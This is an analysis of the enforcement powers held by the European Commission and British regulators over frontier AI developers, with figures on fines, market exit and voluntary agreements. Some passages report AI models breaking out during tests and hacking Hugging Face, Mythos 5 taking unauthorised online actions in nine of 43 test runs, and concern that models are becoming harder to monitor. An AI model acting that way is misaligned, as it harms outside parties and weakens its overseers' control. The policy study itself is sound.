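The European Commission can order a developer to change a model or take it off the European market without first going to court, though the developer can then challenge the order there. California, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before it can make OpenAI stop anything. The Commission has had the power to issue such orders since 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had asked developers many questions but had not announced any orders or fines under these rules.

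### The rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. Makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training ends. It may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists,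 as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

The developer of such a model has four further duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders

The duty to reduce risks goes well beyond California's disclosure rules, because a developer can break EU law by taking weak precautions. But the Act does not say how much risk is too much, so the Commission would have to show that its precautions fell short of a standard that nobody has yet defined in a real case.

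These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which matters little for frontier developers because they replace their models often.

The EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028, but kept the August date for enforcing the model rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role beyond models to many products that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots.

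### From a question to a recall

The Commission's powers run from asking for documents to removing a model from the market.

| Power | What it allows | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Documents and answers by a deadline | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic over their security incidents in October |
| Evaluate a model | Tests by the AI Office or independent experts, with access to the model and even its source code | None |
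| Order measures | Steps to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious systemic risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall | Limits on a model's availability in the EU, or its removal | None |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text on ordering measures, allows the Commission to "request" them from developers. Such a request is effectively binding, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can also fine one that withholds information or denies access for an evaluation.

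Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding. Anthropic made a similar bargain with the US Commerce Department to get Fable 5 back on sale, but in Europe the penalty for breaking such a bargain would be set in advance.

The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The AI Act does not set that condition for ordering a model's withdrawal or recall, but a court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

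### What a fine would cost

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is larger. For a developer with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3%, or about 11 days of that year's turnover.

A developer with an annual turnover of €60 billion, roughly Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, could therefore face a fine of up to €1.8 billion, about two thousand times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. But the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so fast growth makes it smaller relative to current revenue. If the same developer took in €10 billion the year before, the maximum would be €300 million, less than two days of its current revenue.

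Losing the European market could cost a developer much more than a fine. Suppose the developer with €60 billion in annual sales makes 20% of them in the EU, or €12 billion a year. If the Commission took all its models off the market, the lost sales would exceed the €1.8 billion fine after about 55 days and the €300 million fine after about nine.

The value of the European market also limits what the Commission can obtain, because a developer that finds a demand too expensive can leave. Let E be what leaving would cost it. The developer complies only when

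C < min(p × S + R, E)

A developer whose European business is worth €4 billion in profit over the period it cares about will not accept a demand that costs €5 billion, however large the fine for refusing, because it can leave the European market instead. Better testing costs far less than €4 billion, but pausing the training of every new model for half a year might cost more. The US government faces no comparable limit with American developers, since moving a whole company abroad is much harder than ending sales in one region.

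### The first four months of enforcement

Before August, the Commission relied on developers to give it access voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said access would become mandatory once the new powers applied, Agence Europe reported.

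The duty to report incidents may already have had some effect. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before the public knew.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

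OpenAI and Anthropic then voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

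The Commission used modest leverage here. Both companies had chosen what to disclose, and the Commission could then demand more under threat of a fine. It is unclear whether the Commission got what it wanted. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December it was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January.

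Those investigations would run into a gap in the Act, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out during tests and the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but several lawyers doubt that the Act covers them in this way.

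The Commission's case may be stronger against OpenAI. According to The Next Web, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, which OpenAI put on general sale on 9 July. If the break-in happened after that date and involved the same version, OpenAI could not easily describe it as pre-release testing. It could make that argument about the other model if that model was still unreleased.

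The AI Office is also small. About 40 of its 140 staff work on safety, and they have to supervise companies whose largest models cost far more than the office does. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about how much computing power a developer has used.

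Enforcement may be slow even with more staff. Draft procedural rules from October would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and investigative steps could restart that period up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. A fine that arrives in 2031 may not worry a developer much today. Having to withdraw a model would worry it more. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, though he did not say what would count as extreme.

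### Signing the Code of Practice

Developers cannot opt out of the Act, but they can choose how to show that they comply. The simplest way is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Under the safety chapter, a regulator can examine several familiar promises. Signatories must write a safety framework, and they may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, compared with 15 days for a reportable incident in California.

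Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter "over-reach". Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI's choice is surprising if one expects safety rules to be what developers most resist. But the safety chapter mostly asks for work that large developers already do, while the other two touch on what a company trained its models on. That information could help rivals, and people suing over copyright could use it. xAI was consistent about this, since it later sued California over a law on disclosing training data.

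The Code became easier to sign during drafting. Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts in February 2025, and the US government later wrote to the Commission to object. In March, the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of optional ones. The final text calls for outside evaluators, but a developer can go without them if it cannot find anyone qualified or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

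Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. Most of the well-known changes went in the direction the companies wanted, although lobbying may not have caused every one. For example, the drafters could reasonably have thought that discrimination fitted poorly among risks like biological weapons and loss of control.

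Meta has so far received no publicly known penalty for refusing to sign the Code. The Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more questions, and it can take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Yet the two companies closest to a formal investigation, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. Borak mentions Meta's models among those involved in the recent hacking incidents, so a lack of anything to investigate at Meta does not fully explain the difference.

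### What privacy regulators obtained earlier

European officials changed AI companies' conduct years before the AI Act applied, mostly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

The service returned on 28 April, four weeks later. By then OpenAI had published more about how it used personal data and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. It also let people ask it to delete false statements about them and asked Italian users to confirm their age, but it did not have to retrain its models.

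A national regulator got OpenAI to withdraw a popular product within days, which is a strong demand, then let it return in exchange for meeting several weak ones. OpenAI made those changes because the product would otherwise have stayed blocked. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It obtained two changes to training in 2024.

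| Company | What it did in 2024 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, at the regulator's request | Began in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier way to object |
| X | Stopped using some Europeans' posts to train Grok, after the regulator took it to court | Agreed never to use the posts collected between May and August 2024; the regulator opened a wider inquiry in April 2025 |

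Meta's delay lasted almost a year, much longer than any of the pauses in 2026. But it affected only one source of data, and Meta kept training its models on other material, including Americans' posts. X gave up about three months of European posts and kept selling Grok. Both companies lost some useful data, but neither had to slow down much.

### Grok's images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of real women and children. X restricted the feature in mid-January 2026. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok to its service.

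The Commission deserves little credit for the restrictions, which came before its investigation. British regulators were also investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. The threat of European action may have contributed, since the Commission had fined X €120 million in December for other breaches of the same law. Because the governments acted within days of one another, nobody can tell which had the most influence.

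European legislators then changed the law through the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Few companies would defend such a product in public, so the ban was unusually easy to pass.

The Digital Services Act could become more important for other developers too. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the act, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, double the maximum for models under the AI Act. But the law covers how a service works and affects its users. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes an analysis by a researcher at the think tank interface, who points out that the law does not regulate how a company trains a model.

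### Products that arrive late

Companies can also avoid European rules for a while by releasing products elsewhere first.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |

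Regulation may not have caused every delay, because companies also stagger releases when they are short of computers or translators. It is fairly clear that regulation delayed Bard. Google had planned to launch it in the EU in June 2023, but the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google waited another month and made changes.

Meta went further, saying in 2024 that it would withhold image-processing versions of its Llama models from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The Llama 4 licence also barred European companies from using those models directly. The models were free to download, so Meta gave up little revenue by withholding them.

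All four products in the table did reach Europe. That suggests the market is worth the trouble of complying with moderate rules. It also makes a threat to leave permanently hard to believe. A company can still gain something from a delay, because European customers waiting for a product may blame their own regulators.

Europeans have had another reason to worry about access since June 2026, when a US export order took Fable 5 off the market and cut them off without any European decision. Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over its models at a hearing on 14 July, according to White. The EU can threaten to exclude a model, but that threat is weaker when Europeans already fear losing access to it.

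### Retaliation from Washington

American developers can also ask their own government for help. The Trump administration treats European digital rules as attacks on American companies and has threatened tariffs over them. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the State Department banned five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

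Trade threats can outweigh a fine. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. Raising tariffs on all those goods by one percentage point would add about €5.3 billion a year in duties, nearly three times the €1.8 billion fine in the earlier example. American importers would pay part of it, but European exporters would lose sales. A commissioner deciding whether to fine a developer would therefore have to consider exporters such as carmakers. The developer knows this and lowers its estimate of p.

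The threats have not stopped European enforcement. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large platforms. President Trump again threatened tariffs, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Still, the New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because doing so would harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

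### Does Europe set the rules for everyone?

The best argument that the EU has more influence than this record suggests is what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the Brussels effect. A company has to follow EU rules to sell in the EU's large market. If making a separate product for that market is expensive, the company will follow the same rules everywhere, even in countries that haven't passed similar laws.

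Frontier models fit this argument in one respect, because a developer is unlikely to train a second model just for Europe. If it tests whether a model can help someone make biological weapons to satisfy the AI Act, Americans benefit from the same test. Protecting the model's weights from theft also benefits people everywhere. And a company that reports an incident to the EU will find it harder to hide that incident from the US government.

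Developers can easily limit their compliance with other rules to Europe. Meta postponed training on Europeans' posts but kept training on Americans', and a developer can switch off a feature for EU users within minutes. A European withdrawal order would not stop a developer from selling the model outside the EU or using it to build the next one.

The Commission has the least power over models that a developer never sells. A company could train a very capable model in the United States and use it only in its own research, as Anthropic has done with its unreleased "Model 2". The AI Act would mostly not apply, even though such a model might escape or speed up the development of more dangerous ones. None of the Commission's listed powers clearly lets it order a pause in training abroad.

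The Commission is therefore also seeking an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It hopes the US midterm elections have made one more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. So far it has failed to persuade Trump, whose government has jurisdiction over most of the companies concerned.

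## What can the United Kingdom compel?

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. British regulators can fine or block online services that spread illegal material, but no British law makes a developer submit a frontier model for testing or delay its release. The government relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose technical experts test models with the developers' permission.

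### What developers let the institute test

The government set up AISI in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The developers were slow to follow through. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI a model to test before release, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". By the end of that year, AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

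The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These cover cooperation on safety research, among other things, but they are statements of intent, so a developer can ignore them without breaking the law. The AI Security Institute nevertheless advertises "priority access to top models".

That access can include models with some safeguards switched off. In 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model took unauthorised actions online in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had given a foreign government this access to one of its most dangerous models, and AISI's report on the test, published in August, embarrassed the company.

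Developers benefit from giving AISI access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Developers would otherwise have to find those flaws themselves or risk attackers finding them. For most releases, then, giving AISI access probably costs a developer little (C in the condition for compliance) and may even save it money.

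### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was less forthcoming when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published no safety report that day. It released a short document 22 days later, and gave details of the tests for dangerous capabilities only on 28 April.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul. They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say which outside bodies had tested the model. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that AISI had been among the testers, but said it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

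Google's excuse for the late report was that the March release was experimental. That is hard to accept, because Google opened the model to all its free users within days. Its better defence is the wording of the Seoul commitments, under which companies agreed to be open about their safety work and to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", but with no deadline. I think Google plainly failed to do what a reader of the commitments would have expected, though a lawyer could argue that it kept them.

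The government had no legal power to penalise Google, and there is no public sign that it did. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it said AISI had received early access. The letter may have helped, but Google had other reasons to improve, including the EU code of practice it had signed in the meantime.

### When Washington objects

In June 2026, AISI lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was still testing them, because of the US export order. This happened even though the UK is a close US ally and AISI was testing for the kind of danger the order was supposed to address.

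It happened again in September, this time without an order. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model to a group of US organisations but not to AISI, which it had never before left out of its pre-release tests. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

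The Trump administration dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, starting from the Politico report. The gap was at least 32 days if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1, on 9 September.

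It isn't clear why the US government changed its position. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions work with developers and the US government, so British diplomacy may have contributed. But the administration was also becoming more supportive of safety measures generally, and US agencies may have finished their own tests.

Anthropic's conduct is easier to explain, because refusing the White House could have brought another export letter, whereas the UK government had no way to penalise it for refusing AISI. Even a developer that values its relationship with both governments will side with the one that can take its product off the market.

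The US government also influences who can use the models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need the administration's approval for the partners they give early access to. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. If they are right, a British bank that wants to use a new model to secure its software may need the US government's approval as well as the developer's.

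### The bill that keeps not arriving

The Labour government set out its plans for legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, soon after it took office. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond recount in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration.

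The latest King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government chose instead to put AI measures into reforms of particular sectors, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK The King’s Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026).

Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has given a different reason for waiting. Narayan said at Labour's conference that the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

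This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer cited in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue over training on unlicensed material, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. More importantly, British copyright law does little about models trained abroad, and nearly all the models that worry British officials come from other countries. When Getty Images sued the image-generation company Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

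By 12 October, Narayan was saying that "we will legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. But that bill mainly regulates essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, and their IT suppliers. As it stands, the bill would do more to make victims report an attack than to make a developer disclose that its model was responsible.

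Members of Parliament want much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a cross-party report from November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to require access to models, make developers report incidents or halt a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation gives the government no say when its own assessment of a model differs from the company's.

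Burnham responded to some of this on 30 November, when he proposed four principles for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says only that he had "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help, and it doesn't mention a frontier AI bill. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pressed him on whether developers would cooperate, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

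A law requiring testing would make ordinary cooperation more reliable, but it would not end the UK's dependence on the United States. If Parliament had banned the sale of frontier models in the UK until AISI had tested them, Google would have had to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it to British users. The same law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was selling it only to American organisations. And if the US government asked a developer to keep a model from AISI, the developer could satisfy both governments by keeping the model out of the UK.

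### Ofcom and Grok

Britain does have real power over online services. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can do several things that AISI cannot.

| | AISI, dealing with frontier models | Ofcom, dealing with online services |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Asks the developer | Can demand it, and fine a company that does not answer |
| Largest fine | None | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater |
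| Stopping a product | Can advise against release | Can ask a court to block the service in the UK |

Ofcom uses these powers on small companies as well as large ones. In September 2026, it fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, plus £30,000 for ignoring a binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The site introduced age checks. By contrast, Google paid no fine for giving AISI a model late.

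The larger test came when X users made sexualised images of real people with Grok. In early January 2026, Ofcom contacted X and gave it a few days to explain how it was protecting British users. X said publicly that people who used Grok to make illegal images would face consequences, which put the responsibility on its users. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the law, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports.

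xAI changed the product in two steps. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting. Within a week X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, and that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Ofcom probably contributed to this, but I doubt it was decisive. The initial restriction came after Ofcom's inquiry but before its formal investigation, so the threat of enforcement may have mattered more than any formal step. But X faced pressure from Asian and European governments in the same weeks, and California opened an investigation. British ministers were also promising new laws and openly discussing a ban on X. Complying also cost X little, since X and Grok both stayed in business and few advertisers want to appear beside such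 images.

The case also exposed a gap in the Act, which covers services where users share material with one another. That includes X, but Ofcom said it could not investigate the images people created with the separate Grok app. In February the government promised to extend the rules on illegal content to all chatbots. The extended rules, like the EU's Digital Services Act, would still not govern how a developer trains a model.

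Enforcement is also slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation nine months after opening it. The images stopped much sooner, which suggests that a regulator can have most of its effect before it reaches a decision, provided the company believes a heavy penalty is possible.

### What else Britain can offer or withhold

AISI's expertise is the most useful thing Britain has to offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other countries' safety institutes and independent evaluators, including American ones, already use its testing software, Inspect. But withholding that expertise would be a weak threat. If AISI refused to test a company's model, the company would lose some free help and the government would lose its chance to examine the model. US nonprofits can also increasingly do similar work.

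Public contracts are easier to withhold. For example, the government has chosen Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, and it could make early access for AISI a condition of such deals. Companies would probably agree, since most already give that access. But the threat of losing a contract is unlikely to make a developer act seriously against its own interests, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic.

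Offering sites for data centres gives the government even less bargaining power. Narayan himself says the UK lacks the energy and computing capacity to build the most advanced AI, and developers can build in countries with cheaper power. A government trying to attract data centres will hesitate to attach unwelcome conditions to them.

The UK's remaining leverage is access to its market of about 69 million people, compared with roughly 450 million in the EU. For a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue, 4% of it from the UK, a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue would be $6 billion, or two and a half years of its British sales. As in the EU, the developer could leave the market instead, giving up $2.4 billion a year in sales and less than that in profit. It might still owe a fine for what it did before leaving, but the threat of future fines would no longer influence it.

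In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users, reportedly after the government had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple removed the feature in Britain so that it would not have to weaken it for users everywhere. That August, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that after months of talks with Washington, Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

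Google DeepMind would find it harder to leave, because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. A British law on security, whistleblowers or the internal use of models could therefore affect how the company works, even if it sold nothing in the UK. Its American parent company could move the most sensitive work to California in response, but it would have to persuade many researchers to move too.

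## Do voluntary schemes work better with a government behind them?

The British government has little to threaten developers with if they refuse a test. The US government has also relied mostly on voluntary schemes, but it has shown that it can take a model off the market, and Congress could pass a law. Economists who study pollution have worked out how such threats should affect what companies promise.

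### What a company will promise to avoid a law

The basic model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a polluting company a voluntary standard, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law instead. The company accepts the standard when

V ≤ t × L

Here V is what the voluntary standard would cost the company, L is what complying with the law would cost, and t is the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement. This is the same condition for compliance as before, except that the sanction is a law and goodwill is left out.

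Suppose a law on testing and releases would cost a developer $2 billion, and the developer thinks Congress has a 30% chance of passing it. The developer will accept any voluntary standard that costs up to $600 million. If an election raises the chance to 60%, the limit rises to $1.2 billion. If the president promises a veto and the chance falls to 5%, the limit falls to $100 million. That would pay for a lot of auditing, but it is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

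The $600 million limit is the most a company would accept, and it may get away with much less. A government that can make a final offer could obtain nearly all of it, whereas a company that drafts the terms itself will offer something cheaper. The company will also spend less if signing reduces the chance of a law without eliminating it. If signing cuts that chance from 30% to 20%, the company will spend at most $200 million on its promise.

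A law usually threatens a whole industry, so each company would rather leave the promise to the others. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have reason to join. Suppose a law would cost each company $2 billion and has a 30% chance of passing, and a promise that costs each signatory $200 million would remove that risk for everyone. On average, a signatory gains $400 million and a company that stays out gains $600 million. The signatories will still stay if they are so few that one departure would bring back the risk of the law.

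### When a promise stops a law

A voluntary promise can leave the public worse off, even if the company keeps it, by preventing a stronger law from passing. The damage is greatest when the promise is weak and a strong law was likely. Suppose the law would prevent $10 billion of harm and the promise would prevent $1 billion. If the law had a 30% chance of passing and the promise ends that chance, the public gives up an expected $3 billion to get $1 billion. If the law had only a 5% chance, the public gives up an expected $500 million and comes out ahead.

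A regulator who wanted the law would refuse the bad version of this deal. But in the United States, the White House negotiates promises while Congress writes laws, and a president who opposes regulation may like a promise because it makes a law seem unnecessary.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models voluntary agreements as weak tools that governments turn to because political opposition has already ruled out stronger ones. Such agreements may do some good, but companies have little reason to accept anything expensive when there isn't much of a threat behind the agreement.

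### What happened in the chemical industry

American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. The programme required every member of the main trade association to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

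The codes required companies to run waste-reduction programmes, for example, but let them choose their own targets. Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but members owned roughly a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business.

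Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. A second analysis, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect, but it relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

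The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but the programme's members improved at roughly their old pace. One possible explanation is that the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. Another is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Companies with poor records had a lot to gain from joining, because membership made them harder to tell apart from good ones. They could then adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive work. Membership also gave companies some protection after an accident, because they could say they had followed accepted practice. Antitrust rules limited how far the association could punish its members, who were one another's competitors.

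The American nuclear industry did better with a similar scheme, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. It had fewer companies, which competed less, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish those that misbehaved. The industry's inspection body twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry later tightened its programme. A spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the trade magazine Chemical Processing, Basta calls the move to mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". These changes show that the industry came to accept the case for audits, but they are not evidence that the audits reduced pollution. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise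 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outside checkers.

Governments can also reward companies for joining. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The first aimed to cut toxic releases, and the agency said that joining it would be "enforcement neutral", so members would not get fewer inspections. Members of a later programme could report less often and got more flexible permits.

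### Testing models before release

The US government's main voluntary scheme for AI is pre-release testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that CAISI had made agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release.

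Pre-release testing is one of the middle demands, but developers get something in return. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. A developer may need that help to find out whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had asked for longer, so the administration had reduced its request before any developer had to respond. EY reports that the administration had shelved one draft after White House officials and the industry worried about its effect on innovation.

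The order was still a reversal for Trump. On his first day back in office, he had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The new order also directs officials to make AI-based security tools, including the most capable models, easier for defenders to get, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). A developer that cooperates with the tests may therefore find customers through the same order.

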